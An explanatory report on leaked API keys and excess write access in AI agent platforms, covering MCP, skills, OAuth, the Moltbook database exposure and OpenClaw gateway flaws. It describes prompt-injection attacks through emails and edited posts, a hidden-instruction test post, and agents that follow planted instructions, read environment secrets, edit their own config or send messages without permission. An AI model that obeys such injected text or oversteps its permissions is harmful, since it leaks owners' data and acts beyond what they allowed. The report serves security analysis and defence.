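# Exposed API keys and excessive write access in AI agent platforms

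## What are agent platforms, and how do keys and permissions work in them?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by operating other software. It might search a database, edit a file or send an email, then use the result to choose its next step. An agent platform is the software or service that runs agents, connects them to tools and data, or lets them interact with one another. To work in someone's mailbox or code repository, an agent usually needs an API key, a secret string that a program sends to a service to show that it is authorized. Many tasks also need write access, which is permission to create, change or delete data, code, settings or messages.

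Security researchers have repeatedly found that keys leak on deployed platforms and that agents there have more write access than their tasks require. Both problems are older than AI agents, but now a language model chooses which permissions to use, partly based on text that strangers wrote.

A mail assistant illustrates most of how an AI agent works. It reads its owner's incoming mail, searches the owner's private files for information it needs to reply, and can send mail in the owner's name.

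### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle at the centre of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way. For the mail assistant it would run like this:

1. The platform assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and a new email in which a colleague asks for the latest budget.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it requests a file search for "budget".
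3. An ordinary program runs the search and appends the result to the prompt.
4. The model reads the longer prompt and requests another call, this time to send a reply with the budget attached. The program sends it.
5. The model produces a message with no tool call in it, telling the owner that the budget has gone out, and the loop stops.

A single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls, which is more than most owners would care to approve one by one.

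The model does not run tools itself. According to *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, the model outputs a structured request, a program runs the operation, and the model receives only the tool's description and the result. A key can therefore stay in the program and out of the text the model is given, but whether it does depends on how the developer built the agent. For example, the developer might store the key in an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to the programs it starts, and give the model a shell tool, which runs arbitrary commands. The model can then request a command that prints the key, which puts the key in the prompt.

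The prompt also mixes material with very different levels of authority. Codex labels each part by role to indicate how much weight it should carry, with system and developer instructions above the user's. But the model still has to interpret all of it as text, and nothing in the loop forces it to treat the body of an email as information only. Because the platform includes earlier messages and tool calls in later prompts, a sentence from Monday's email can still be in the prompt when the model handles Tuesday's.

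### Four kinds of platform

Self-hosted personal agents run on the owner's laptop or a rented server and connect to mail, chat, calendars and files. OpenClaw, an open-source program, is the best-known example. The owner is also the agent's system administrator, even if they have no experience in that role.

Coding agents such as Codex read repositories, run tests and push changes. According to *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), they typically inherit whatever credentials the developer's machine already holds, such as a login key for servers, an access token for the code host GitHub, a cloud profile or a token for publishing packages. Some have partial restrictions on what they can do. For example, the sandbox Bolin describes restricts Codex's own shell tool, but tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

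Companies also offer hosted services where customers build agents or send records of their agents' runs for monitoring. One such service may hold keys for many customers. The records are sensitive too, because a tool that fails can write an API key into its error log. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) lists this among the risks for cloud-hosted agents.

Other platforms are networks where agents post to one another. The prominent example is Moltbook, a discussion site for agents. Agents on these networks take each other's posts as input, so anyone who can write posts can put text in front of many models. With permission to edit other agents' posts, a person can do this under a name that the agents reading it may already have reason to trust. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenClaw and Moltbook together as its case study of real-world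 security failures.

### How MCP servers and skills attach tools

An agent needs a program to search files or send mail, and until recently developers wrote a separate one for each combination of agent and service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard that lets agents discover and call outside tools. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C, a single connector that replaces many different cables.

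An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through this standard. It can run on the user's machine or elsewhere on the internet. The agent application gets a list of tools from each server, gives the list to the model, and passes the model's tool calls to the servers. The server usually holds the credential for the service behind it. When the mail assistant's model calls the tool for sending a message, the call goes to the MCP server for mail, which adds the key and contacts the mail provider.

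MCP's designers meant to keep servers separate, so that the file server cannot look into the mail server or read the whole conversation. This separation ends in the model's prompt, because results from the file server enter the prompt and the model can copy them into a call to the mail server. The owner wants the model to do this when a colleague asks for the budget, but an attacker would also want it to.

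Under the Model Context Protocol specification for tools, a human "should" always be able to refuse a call. In standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so an application can leave the human out and still conform. The protocol's authorization mechanism is entirely optional. Servers that communicate over the web should use the OAuth system described below, while local servers should take their credentials from the environment, where a shell command can also find them.

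A skill is an installable folder of written instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability. According to Agent Skills, the site for the open format, agents load skills in three stages. At startup, the agent reads only each skill's name and description. When a task seems to match a skill, it reads the full instructions. It then follows them, running any bundled scripts as needed. A skill for the mail assistant might contain instructions for handling invoices the way the owner likes and a script that extracts the totals.

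Installing a stranger's skill means accepting both their instructions and their code, and the code runs with the agent's permissions. Anthropic, which devised the format, warns in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) that a malicious skill can direct the model to send data out or take unintended actions. It advises users to install skills only from sources they trust and to audit the rest file by file.

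### Keys, tokens and scopes

An API key is normally a bearer credential, which means that anyone who holds it can use it from any machine. The term comes from the standard for bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party who possesses it can use in any way that any other possessor can. According to the security notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026), requests made with a stolen token therefore appear legitimate to the service that receives them.

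OAuth improves on the plain key by making access delegated, limited and temporary. If the mail assistant uses it, the owner signs in on the mail provider's own page and approves a list of permissions. The provider then issues the assistant an access token, so the assistant never receives the owner's password. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes the roles using a similar example in which the assistant is the client, the file store is the resource server that checks tokens, and a separate authorization server issues them. The sample token in Jones and Hardt's standard lasts an hour. It comes with a refresh token, a second secret that the client can exchange for new access tokens, so a thief who gets both may keep access after the hour ends.

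OAuth tokens are usually still bearer credentials, so a stolen one works as well for the thief as for the assistant until it expires. Many agent tools lack even the protection of expiry. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Static keys and personal access tokens typically stay valid for a long time or until someone revokes them.

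A credential's scope is the set of actions and data that it permits. Google has separate Gmail scopes for viewing messages and settings, for sending mail, for reading and sending without permanent deletion, and for full control, including permanent deletion. For Drive, its file storage service, Google's *Restricted Scopes* lists a read-only scope and a general one. The mail assistant needs only to view messages, send mail and read files. A developer in a hurry can instead request full control of both mail and files, and the assistant will work just as well in a demonstration.

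Google classes the Gmail scopes for viewing mail as "restricted", which requires the heaviest review, and the scope for sending it as "sensitive", which requires a lighter one. This ranking makes sense if the concern is how much personal data a program can see. But for an agent that reads mail from strangers, sending is the permission that lets the data out. No Gmail scope limits whom the agent can write to, so even the narrowest scope that allows sending lets it email anyone.

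Under the MCP authorization rules, a server can specify the necessary scopes when it rejects an agent's request. If it doesn't, the client should request every scope the server lists. That list is supposed to be minimal. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes listing all possible scopes as a common mistake, because a single stolen token then gives access to data and tools unrelated to the task.

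Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization establishes what the caller may do. In Jones and Hardt's standard, a web service returns error code 401 when authentication fails because a token is expired or invalid, and 403 when a valid token lacks the necessary scope. (Confusingly, the official label for 401 is "Unauthorized".) Authorization can also be finer than a scope. Row-level security, for instance, uses database rules to control who may read or change each row. A leaked key passes authentication, so what a thief can do with it depends entirely on authorization.

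### Prompt injection and misused authority

An attacker does not always need a key. Prompt injection is text written so that an agent that reads it will treat it as an instruction. A temp told to open the office post and deal with it might send copies of the personnel files to someone who requested them on plausible letterhead. The mail assistant runs the same risk with every message it receives. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has patched the vulnerability.

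The temp in that story is also a confused deputy, the security term for a program that is tricked into using its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them. The attacker doesn't need to steal a credential. Ganesan describes this happening through GitHub's MCP server in 2025, when a malicious issue (a public comment reporting a problem) caused an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents in a public one. The agent's single token covered every repository that its user could reach.

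Prompt injection is only one way to confuse a deputy. Goel describes a company-wide assistant that runs on the company's own credentials, so that an employee with no access to a repository can simply ask the assistant for its contents. MCP makes this easier to get wrong because the protocol does not inherently carry the user's identity from the agent application to the server, a gap that Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* connects to the confused deputy. The Model Context Protocol's security guide has a more technical variant, involving MCP servers that act as go-betweens to another company's service under one shared identity:

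- A user approves the go-between once, and the other service leaves a cookie in the user's browser to record the approval.
- An attacker registers a program of their own with the go-between and sends the user a link.
- The user clicks. The other service finds the cookie and skips the approval screen, and the go-between hands the attacker a code that the attacker can exchange for access as that user.

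Ambient authority is the set of permissions a program has because of where it runs, without anyone granting them for the task. Many office printers, for example, accept jobs from any device on the office network, so a visitor who connects to the network can print. Similarly, if the mail assistant runs on a laptop that also stores the owner's cloud login, any shell command it runs can use that login, even though answering mail doesn't require it.

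Goel tested several of these mechanisms on a minimal agent running GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, with ten runs per scenario and no defences. The agent followed instructions planted in repository files in 90% of runs and accessed secrets in its environment in 100%. In 40%, it used the shell when simple file tools would have been enough. These results are weak evidence of how often this happens in real use, because each scenario was run only ten times, on one model, and was designed to bring out the problem. Newer models may well resist better. The results do show that a secret can leak even when every component works as designed.

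The standard answer is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. Some cars come with a valet key that starts the engine and does not open the boot. For the mail assistant, least privilege would mean read-only access to files, perhaps to a single folder, and no cloud login within reach. How much this helps depends on what the attacker has:

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do | What stops it |
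|---|---|---|
| A leaked read-only key for mail and files | Read everything in scope, from any machine | The key expires or the owner revokes it |
| A leaked read-write key for mail and files | Read everything in scope, send mail as the owner, and change or delete files | The key expires or the owner revokes it |
| A malicious email and no key | Get the assistant to search the files and send out what it finds, if the model obeys | The model ignores the text, or the assistant lacks the permissions; a new key changes nothing |

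Read-only access to a mailbox is more dangerous than it sounds, because many websites reset passwords by email. A thief who can read the owner's mail can request a reset on another site, open the link, and gain write access to an account that the leaked key never covered.

Unlike someone with a leaked key, an attacker who sends a malicious email has to get past the model's judgement and can reach only what the assistant can reach while it is running. Removing the assistant's permission to send mail would block the most direct way to get the files out, but the assistant could then only draft replies. Data might still leak in other ways. For example, an agent that can also open web pages can give data away in the address it requests.

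## What did the open Moltbook database expose, and why did write access matter?

Moltbook is a discussion site, laid out like Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026. By his account, reported in Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, he installed OpenClaw on a new Mac mini, named his agent Clawd Clawderberg and described the site he wanted, and they soon had a working version. He wrote on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. Five days after he began, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents as users.

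Late on 31 January, anyone who looked through the code of Moltbook's web pages could still read almost everything in its database and rewrite the posts. Jameson O'Reilly, a hacker who had already reported flaws in OpenClaw, demonstrated the problem to 404 Media, which published *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*. The cloud security company Wiz found the problem independently, and its *Hacking Moltbook* is the fullest account. Wiz sells protection against this kind of mistake, so it had a reason to emphasize how serious it was. O'Reilly's demonstration supports the central finding, but most of the figures come from Wiz alone.

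### A public key and a missing rule

Moltbook stored its data on Supabase, a database hosting service. On a traditional website, the browser sends requests to the owner's server, and only the server queries the database. Supabase lets the browser query the database directly, which saves the developer from writing much of the server code. The web page must then include a key, which any visitor can read.

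Supabase therefore issues two kinds of key. The publishable key identifies the project, and developers may put it in a web page. The secret key bypasses the database's access rules and must stay on machines the developer controls. Supabase's *API keys* compares the publishable key to one that opens only a building's lobby, and the secret key to a master key.

The key Wiz found in Moltbook's page code was a publishable one. In Supabase's *Securing your data*, the company describes such a key as safe to expose, provided that the developer has turned on row-level security (RLS). Supabase's *Row Level Security* explains what happens when a request arrives:

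1. Supabase assigns the request a role. A visitor who has not signed in gets the role `anon`.
2. The database checks its grants, which determine the operations each role may perform on each table. On many projects a new table starts with every privilege granted to `anon`, including inserting, updating and deleting.
3. If RLS is on for that table, the database applies its policies. A policy is a condition that the database adds to every query, such as "only rows that belong to the person asking". If RLS is on and the developer has written no policy, the visitor gets nothing.
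4. The database returns or changes whichever rows are left.

With RLS off, the database skips the third step, and the broad grants from the second step alone determine access. Anyone with the public key can then reach the whole database. Wiz checked for this by requesting a few agents' names and tokens. A protected table would have returned an empty list or an error, but this one returned the tokens, including those of the site's most popular agents.

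Reading and changing data need separate policies. On a site like Moltbook, sensible policies would let everyone read a post but only its author edit it. An update policy can have two conditions, one for which existing rows a user may change and another for what a row may look like afterwards. The second condition can stop a user from reassigning their own row to someone else. If the developer leaves it out, the database also applies the first condition to the updated row.

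RLS also restricts access by row, not by column. Moltbook stored each agent's secret token in the same row as its name and karma score (the points an agent collects from votes). A policy that let anyone view agents' profiles would therefore have exposed the tokens too, unless the developer had restricted the columns separately or kept the tokens in another table. Wiz traces the exposure to "a single Supabase configuration setting", which slightly understates what Moltbook had to do, because RLS is enabled separately for each table and someone still has to decide each table's rules.

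### What the tables held

Wiz then found other tables by requesting ones that did not exist, which returned error messages suggesting the names of real ones. A second query interface provided a description of the database's structure. Wiz counted about 4.75 million exposed records in total, including votes, follows and notifications.

The most widely reported number was 1.5 million API keys. These were Moltbook's own tokens, one for each registered agent, and they worked only on Moltbook. A thief could use one to post and send messages as that agent, but not to run a model at the owner's expense or open the owner's mailbox. Some coverage left this unclear. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, wrote of "API keys for 1.5 million agents", which a reader could easily mistake for keys to OpenAI or Anthropic accounts. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral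 social media site for AI bots*, more accurately called them bot "passwords".

Most of those tokens probably belonged to accounts that did little or nothing. The database listed only about 17,000 human owners, with an average of 88 agents each, and Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could create accounts. Gal Nagli, who led the work at Wiz, told Nolan that he could register a million agents in minutes. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) counted 27,269 agents in an archive of the site's first nine days. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found about 185,000 active agents in a much larger collection of more than 4 million posts, still far fewer than the 1.5 million registered.

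The leak of private messages was smaller, but more serious for some owners. Wiz found 4,060 unencrypted conversations between agents. Some contained plain-text OpenAI API keys that agents had sent each other, assuming the messages were private. Wiz does not say how many keys there were. Unlike Moltbook tokens, these keys gave access to an outside service, so Moltbook's mistake also put owners' OpenAI accounts at risk.

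Wiz's headline figure is 35,000 exposed email addresses, but the two tables it describes total more than 46,000 entries. One held more than 17,000 owners, and the other held 29,631 "additional" addresses from people who had signed up early for a planned developer product. Wiz does not explain the difference. Some owners may have signed up for both, and some owner records may have had no address, since Wiz's sample query filtered out empty ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* gives 30,000, which is close to the size of the second table alone. Nolan's "tens of thousands" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

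### Keys in public posts

Some agents may also have revealed secrets in public posts and comments, which database access rules would not have prevented. Zhang and colleagues searched all 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments in their archive for text that looked like sensitive information. They found 572 matches for API key patterns, from 101 agents. At least one string had the format of an Anthropic key.

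A match shows only that a string has the expected format. It could be a working key, a revoked one, an invented example or a placeholder copied from a tutorial, and Zhang and colleagues do not report testing any of the matches. Repetition may also inflate the count, since about half of the comments in the archive were exact copies of a template. However, a pattern search misses any secret without a distinctive format, such as an ordinary password. The 101 agents are about 0.4% of those in the archive, which suggests that most agents were not posting keys in a recognizable form, though a single working key can still cause its owner trouble.

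The full scan covered eight categories and produced 25,376 matches, but that total is a poor measure of leaked credentials because it includes mentions of system prompts, file paths and phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". One agent accounted for 8,118 of the matches, all environment variables, network addresses and internal links. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some operators were running automated tools to extract credentials from other people's agents. The counts are consistent with that explanation, but also with an agent that kept publishing its own logs.

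### Three hours of repairs

Wiz published a timeline of how it and Moltbook closed the database:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook's maintainer by direct message on X |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports that anyone can read the agents table, including tokens |
| 23:29 | First fix: Moltbook secures the tables for agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Second fix: Moltbook secures private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
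| 00:31 | Wiz discovers that it can still change any post |
| 00:44 | Third fix: Moltbook blocks these changes |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, including the 29,631 early signups |
| 01:00 | Final fix: Moltbook secures the remaining tables |

The final fix came just over three hours after first contact, which is quick, especially on a Saturday. But the first two rounds of fixes dealt with tables that held private information or records of agents' activity. The posts were public, and it seems nobody thought they needed protection. For 75 minutes after the first fix, anyone with the key from the web page could still rewrite any post on the site.

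Wiz proved this by replacing the title and text of an existing post with a notice that it was testing a security flaw. Wiz calls its review "non-intrusive", which isn't quite accurate because it edited somebody else's post. After the third fix, Nagli could no longer change the post back, and Moltbook's team deleted it a few hours later.

Tokens copied before the tables were secured would keep working until Moltbook cancelled them, because they were bearer credentials. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the site went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's token before it restarted on 3 February. Li's draft gives both 31 January and 1 February as the start of the shutdown, but the later date fits the 44 hours better.

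The reset locked out agents running unattended until their owners noticed and reconfigured them. Li sorted agents by how regularly they posted, on the theory that irregular timing suggests a person is prompting the agent. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents posting had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Agents left to run on their own were slower to return. The reset also could not cancel the OpenAI keys in the private messages, because only OpenAI or the keys' owners could do that.

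### Why changing posts is worse than copying them

Write access mattered because someone who could edit the posts on Moltbook could choose what other people's agents read next, while copying the database only revealed what was in it that day.

Many of those agents ran on OpenClaw, which has a feature called a heartbeat. Li describes it as a timer that wakes the agent every four hours or more to browse Moltbook and decide whether to post or comment. The posts the agent reads go into its model's prompt, so they carry the same risk of prompt injection as a stranger's email. An attacker who edits a popular post can therefore put a command in front of many agents within a few hours, without their owners clicking on anything.

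What the command could do depends on the agent. Nolan reports security researcher Simon Willison's warning about a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The mail assistant has all three. Moltbook exposed every visiting agent to untrusted content and gave it a way to communicate, since an agent that can post publicly can publish its owner's secrets. If the owner had also connected that agent to their mail or files, it had all three.

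Anyone could already post malicious content on Moltbook without write access to the database, simply by registering an agent. Li cites an analysis by the Simula Research Laboratory that found prompt injection payloads in 2.6% of the site's content. Zhang and colleagues describe one post with instructions hidden in its formatting code, which told any agent that parsed them to reply with "PINEAPPLE" and its username. The post appears to have been a test of which agents would obey.

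With write access, an attacker could change posts that already had an audience and make the new words appear under a well-known agent's name, whereas an attacker posting from a new account would still have to find readers. An owner might check the day's popular posts in the morning and find them harmless, but an attacker could change them before the owner's agent read them in the afternoon. Wiz notes that an intruder could have defaced the entire site. An intruder could presumably also have overwritten any posts that warned other agents about the attack.

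The leaked tokens offered some of the same power, because a thief could use them to publish new posts as any agent. If a database contains credentials, someone who can only read it may still be able to use those credentials to write, even when the database itself accepts no changes.

Nobody has shown that the exposed database or its write access harmed an agent or its owner. Wiz's test edit contained no instructions, and Wiz does not report that any agent acted on it. Roytburg wrote that "potentially millions of agents" could have picked up malicious instructions and acted on them automatically. That number is almost certainly too high because so few of the registered agents were active, and an agent may well ignore an instruction it reads.

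The closest measurement comes from Zhang and colleagues, who classified replies to posts that their software had flagged as attacks. They labelled 4.9% of the replies as compliant and 7.5% as defensive because they warned about the post or reported it. Another 17.0% discussed the post as an interesting philosophical question. The classification relies on keywords, and many of the flagged posts were manifestos urging agents to free themselves from human control. Agreeing with a manifesto doesn't show that an agent would open its owner's files, so the 4.9% is a poor guide to how many agents would have followed a harmful command.

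Somebody may still have misused the flaw. Wiz's account contains no access logs, so it does not show who else got in before the repairs. O'Reilly's discovery shows that the flaw was not hard to find. Wiz concludes that the open database casts doubt on all posts, votes and karma scores from that period.

### After the breach

On 10 March 2026, five weeks after the restart, Meta announced that it was acquiring Moltbook, as reported in Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). Meta did not disclose the price.

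The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quotes an internal post by Meta's Vishal Shah about Moltbook's appeal. Shah wrote that Moltbook's team had given agents a way to verify their identity, with a registry that ties each agent to a human owner. Less than six weeks earlier, anyone with a web browser could have taken over any identity on the site. Meta said existing customers could keep using Moltbook temporarily.

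By June, Moltbook claimed about 2.9 million registered agents. It listed 206,839 of them, about one in fourteen, as verified by a human owner.

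## Why were thousands of OpenClaw agents reachable from the internet?

Many of the agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, which people install on their own machines. It was released in November 2025 as Clawdbot (Krebs on Security, 2026). By the end of January 2026, it had been renamed twice, and an internet scan had found more than 21,000 copies that anyone could contact. On an ordinary computer, OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from that computer. A copy could appear in the scan only if its owner had opened it to outside connections or installed it in a way that did so automatically.

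### One program with everything attached

OpenClaw's central component is the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the owner's machine. It stays logged in to the owner's messaging accounts, such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack, and passes incoming messages to a language model. It also runs the tools the model requests, which can include a shell, the file system and a web browser. The gateway can also run commands on other devices the owner pairs with it. The owner manages all of this from a control page in the browser.

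Anyone who logs in to the gateway can use everything attached to it. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the gateway by default runs shell commands on its own machine without asking for approval. Everyone who can message an agent shares that agent's permissions, so a shared agent has the same weakness as the company-wide assistant that Goel describes.

The gateway keeps its credentials in local files. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises owners to assume that anything in the program's folder may contain secrets. One file can hold the gateway's token, another holds the WhatsApp login, and databases hold the keys for model providers and MCP servers. The folder also contains transcripts of past sessions, which may include passwords the owner pasted into a chat.

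The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, noted in a threat analysis that OpenClaw stored tokens and keys without encryption. File permissions can stop other users of the computer from reading them, but not the agent, because its shell commands normally run under the same user account as the gateway.

Even read-only access to the gateway could expose keys. In March 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-ppwq-6v66-5m6j* (2026) described a flaw in the status information that the gateway sent to clients with read permission. If an owner had embedded a credential in a messaging service's URL, the status information included that credential. As with Moltbook's tokens, a client with read-only access might then use the credential to write.

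### How a local program ended up online

Sources disagree about whether OpenClaw was reachable from the internet by default. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports a finding by the security-rating company SecurityScorecard that OpenClaw automatically listened on every network connection, including the public internet. But Underhill (2026) wrote in *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* that it was designed to listen only locally, and that many owners had exposed it for convenience.

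Both descriptions may be right for different installations. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the gateway listens locally on an ordinary machine but on all network interfaces when it detects that it is running in a container. Containers are packaged environments commonly used on servers. OpenClaw's *Security* describes this exception as deliberate. These pages describe the current program, and the defaults may have been different in January.

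Many of the exposed copies were on rented servers. About 30% of those in the January scan were at Alibaba Cloud, and SecurityScorecard later put the share at 45%. Owners have to reach these servers over a network. Underhill notes that OpenClaw's documentation recommended using an encrypted tunnel, which takes more work than opening the port to everyone.

Another common way to reach a home or office machine is a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and passes them on to a program behind it. This can defeat a gateway that automatically trusts local connections:

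1. The owner installs a proxy on the same machine as the gateway, perhaps to use the agent from a phone.
2. A stranger's request reaches the proxy.
3. The proxy opens its own connection to the gateway and passes the request along.
4. The gateway checks where the connection started, finds its own machine's address, and treats the stranger as a local user.

Office staff would make the same mistake if they assumed that every call from an internal extension came from a colleague, when the switchboard also routes outside calls through internal extensions.

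Proxies can record the original caller's address in a header, a line of information attached to the request. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the gateway now looks for these headers. If they come from a proxy that the owner has not listed as trusted, the gateway does not treat the connection as local, and it rejects the connection if the owner has turned authentication off.

Listing the proxy as trusted creates a new risk, because a stranger can send a request that already contains a forwarding header with a false address. The proxy needs to overwrite that header, and the documentation warns against a common configuration that only adds to it.

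A related problem appeared in July. GitLab's *GHSA-rggc-m335-3wvj* (2026) covers installations where a proxy on the gateway's machine checks who the user is and passes that identity to the gateway in a header. Another program on that machine could contact the gateway directly and supply its own header. An attacker would first need a way to run something on the machine, but prompt injection may provide one if the agent has a shell.

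### A link that gave away the token

A second flaw, listed as CVE-2026-25253 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, affected gateways that were not on the internet. The control page stored the gateway's access token to log the owner in. It also read the gateway address from the link that opened the page and connected to that address without asking the owner.

An attacker could therefore send the owner a link containing the address of the attacker's server. When the owner clicked it, the control page sent the token to that server. The token was a bearer credential, so the attacker could use it to log in as the owner. Techzine rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10 and describes the result as full control of the agent.

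Restricting the gateway to local connections did not prevent this attack, because the owner's browser was usually on the same machine. A malicious web page could use the browser to connect to the gateway and send it the stolen token. A firewall that blocks incoming connections would not stop this, because the browser makes the connection locally.

OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in the version of 29 January, two days before the scan that found 21,000 copies.

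### What the exposure counts measured

| Source of the count | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Web pages with one of two older OpenClaw titles | 21,639 |
| SecurityScorecard, first search | February | Web pages matched by title | 24,034 |
| SecurityScorecard, addresses | February | Internet addresses with an exposed control page | 28,663 |
| SecurityScorecard, final search | February | Copies matched by the site's icon | 40,214 |
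| Shodan | May | Search results | About 65,000 |
| ZoomEye | May | Search results | About 180,000 |

Censys, a company that scans the internet, probably counted too few agents. It searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "Clawdbot Control", so it would have missed any page that already used the OpenClaw name. Underhill adds that proxies and tunnels may have hidden other copies.

Techzine reports that exposure "grew in real time" during SecurityScorecard's study, from 24,034 copies of OpenClaw to 40,214. Some of that increase may be real, because it was spreading quickly. But SecurityScorecard also switched from matching page titles to matching icons, which can find copies that the first search missed. The figures don't show how much of the increase came from each. Of the 40,214 copies, 23,505 had an active control page.

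Shodan and ZoomEye are search engines for devices connected to the internet. Adding their results gives 245,000, but this probably counts many machines twice, because both search the same internet. The combined total would be 180,000 if ZoomEye found every machine that Shodan did, and 245,000 only if they had none in common. Such search engines can also list a machine more than once or keep an entry after the machine has gone offline, so even 180,000 may be too high for the number of agents running at one time.

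These totals count agents that scans could find, not agents that an attacker could take over. Underhill reports that most of the copies Censys found still required a token. An attacker who can reach a login page can still guess tokens or wait for a new flaw, so these owners were worse off than those whose gateways stayed private.

SecurityScorecard's more alarming figure was 12,812 copies open to remote code execution, meaning that an attacker could run their own commands on the machine. Techzine doesn't explain how the company reached it, but mentions that most copies were running versions older than the January fix and lists three flaws in those versions. If the rating rests on them, it needs some care:

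- CVE-2026-25253 requires the owner to click a link.
- CVE-2026-25157 involves a malicious project path in the Mac app.
- CVE-2026-24763 lets commands escape from a sandbox (a restricted environment for running them), so the attacker must first get a command into the sandbox.

None of the three vulnerabilities lets a stranger take over a gateway just by connecting to it. The first also worked against private gateways, which no scan can count. So 12,812 is a reasonable estimate of how many exposed copies needed an urgent update, but the number attackers could have taken over may be very different.

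SecurityScorecard also linked 549 exposed copies to earlier data breaches, but that doesn't show that OpenClaw caused any of them. Cloud companies reassign internet addresses between customers, and a machine with one badly secured program may well have others.

According to Techzine, an attacker who got in could access the contents of the credentials folder, login keys for other servers, browser profiles and password databases, and could send WhatsApp or Telegram messages as the owner.

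### Writing outside the limits

Blocking outside access to the gateway does not limit what the agent itself can change. OpenClaw has an optional sandbox to limit those changes, but in April 2026 its developers fixed four more flaws, including CVE-2026-44112, which allowed writes outside the sandbox. An agent that can alter a script or settings file that the host machine later uses may be able to run its own commands on that machine.

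An agent could also change the gateway's settings. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* describes a tool that let the model edit the configuration, except for a list of protected settings. The developers maintained the list by hand, and it became outdated as they added settings. A model misled by prompt injection could then change settings that control command execution, network connections or where credentials go. The model needed access to a tool meant for the owner, but its changes would persist after the malicious message was gone.

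A list of settings the model is allowed to change would have been safer than a list of forbidden ones. If developers forget to add a new setting to the forbidden list, the model can change it. The same mistake with a list of permitted settings stops the model from changing the new setting, and someone eventually reports the problem.

### Which weaknesses people reported

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* by Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (October 2026), is the broadest study of OpenClaw's problems and draws on reports from users and developers. The researchers collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums, dated January to July 2026, and used two language models to pick out those that might concern security. Human reviewers narrowed the 1,218 candidates to 162. The researchers added 180 reports from OpenClaw's issue tracker, selected from 358 with a security label.

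They then matched each report to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. One report could describe several, and the total came to 521 instances of 59 types, in eight groups:

| Group | Share | Typical report |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 35.3% | Exposed gateways, weak login, permissions that are too broad |
| Exposure | 18.4% | Keys, chats or files appearing in outputs and logs |
| Injection | 16.7% | Untrusted text or data that changes what the agent does |
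| Execution | 11.7% | Skills and plugins that run unsafe code |
| Secrets | 6.7% | Poorly protected keys and passwords |
| Network | 4.2% | Services open to the internet, unsafe connections |
| Resources | 3.5% | Endless retries and runaway costs |
| Monitoring | 3.5% | Missing logs, alerts or approvals |

Access is the largest group, but it includes both strangers getting into a gateway and agents exceeding what their owners intended. In one report of the second kind, an owner had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram, and it began sending Discord and Instagram messages without permission. Leaked keys are also hard to isolate because they can fall under either exposure or secrets.

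The percentages describe what people reported, not how often each flaw occurs or how much damage it does. Akhond and colleagues did not test whether anyone could exploit the weaknesses. Reddit posts influence the totals more than issue tracker entries do, because a post contributed about two weaknesses on average and an entry about one. Reddit users are also more likely to notice a message they never sent than a flaw in how the gateway checks permissions.

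The search may have missed many relevant posts. The researchers checked 200 randomly chosen posts that both models had rejected, and none concerned security. With a sample of that size, up to about 1.5% of the roughly 24,000 rejected posts could still be relevant. That would be about 360 posts, more than twice as many as the study included.

### Version 2.0

The project released version 2026.8.1 in August and called it OpenClaw 2.0. By OpenClaw's account, 933 people contributed, and the release contained about half of all code changes ever merged into the program. The main aims were to make installation easier and improve the browser app.

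According to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, the new installer stops any network installation that would put OpenClaw online without authentication. It also searches the machine for the owner's existing AI accounts and API keys and offers to use them. This makes setup easier for beginners, but a new agent can then begin with a credential that the owner created for something else.

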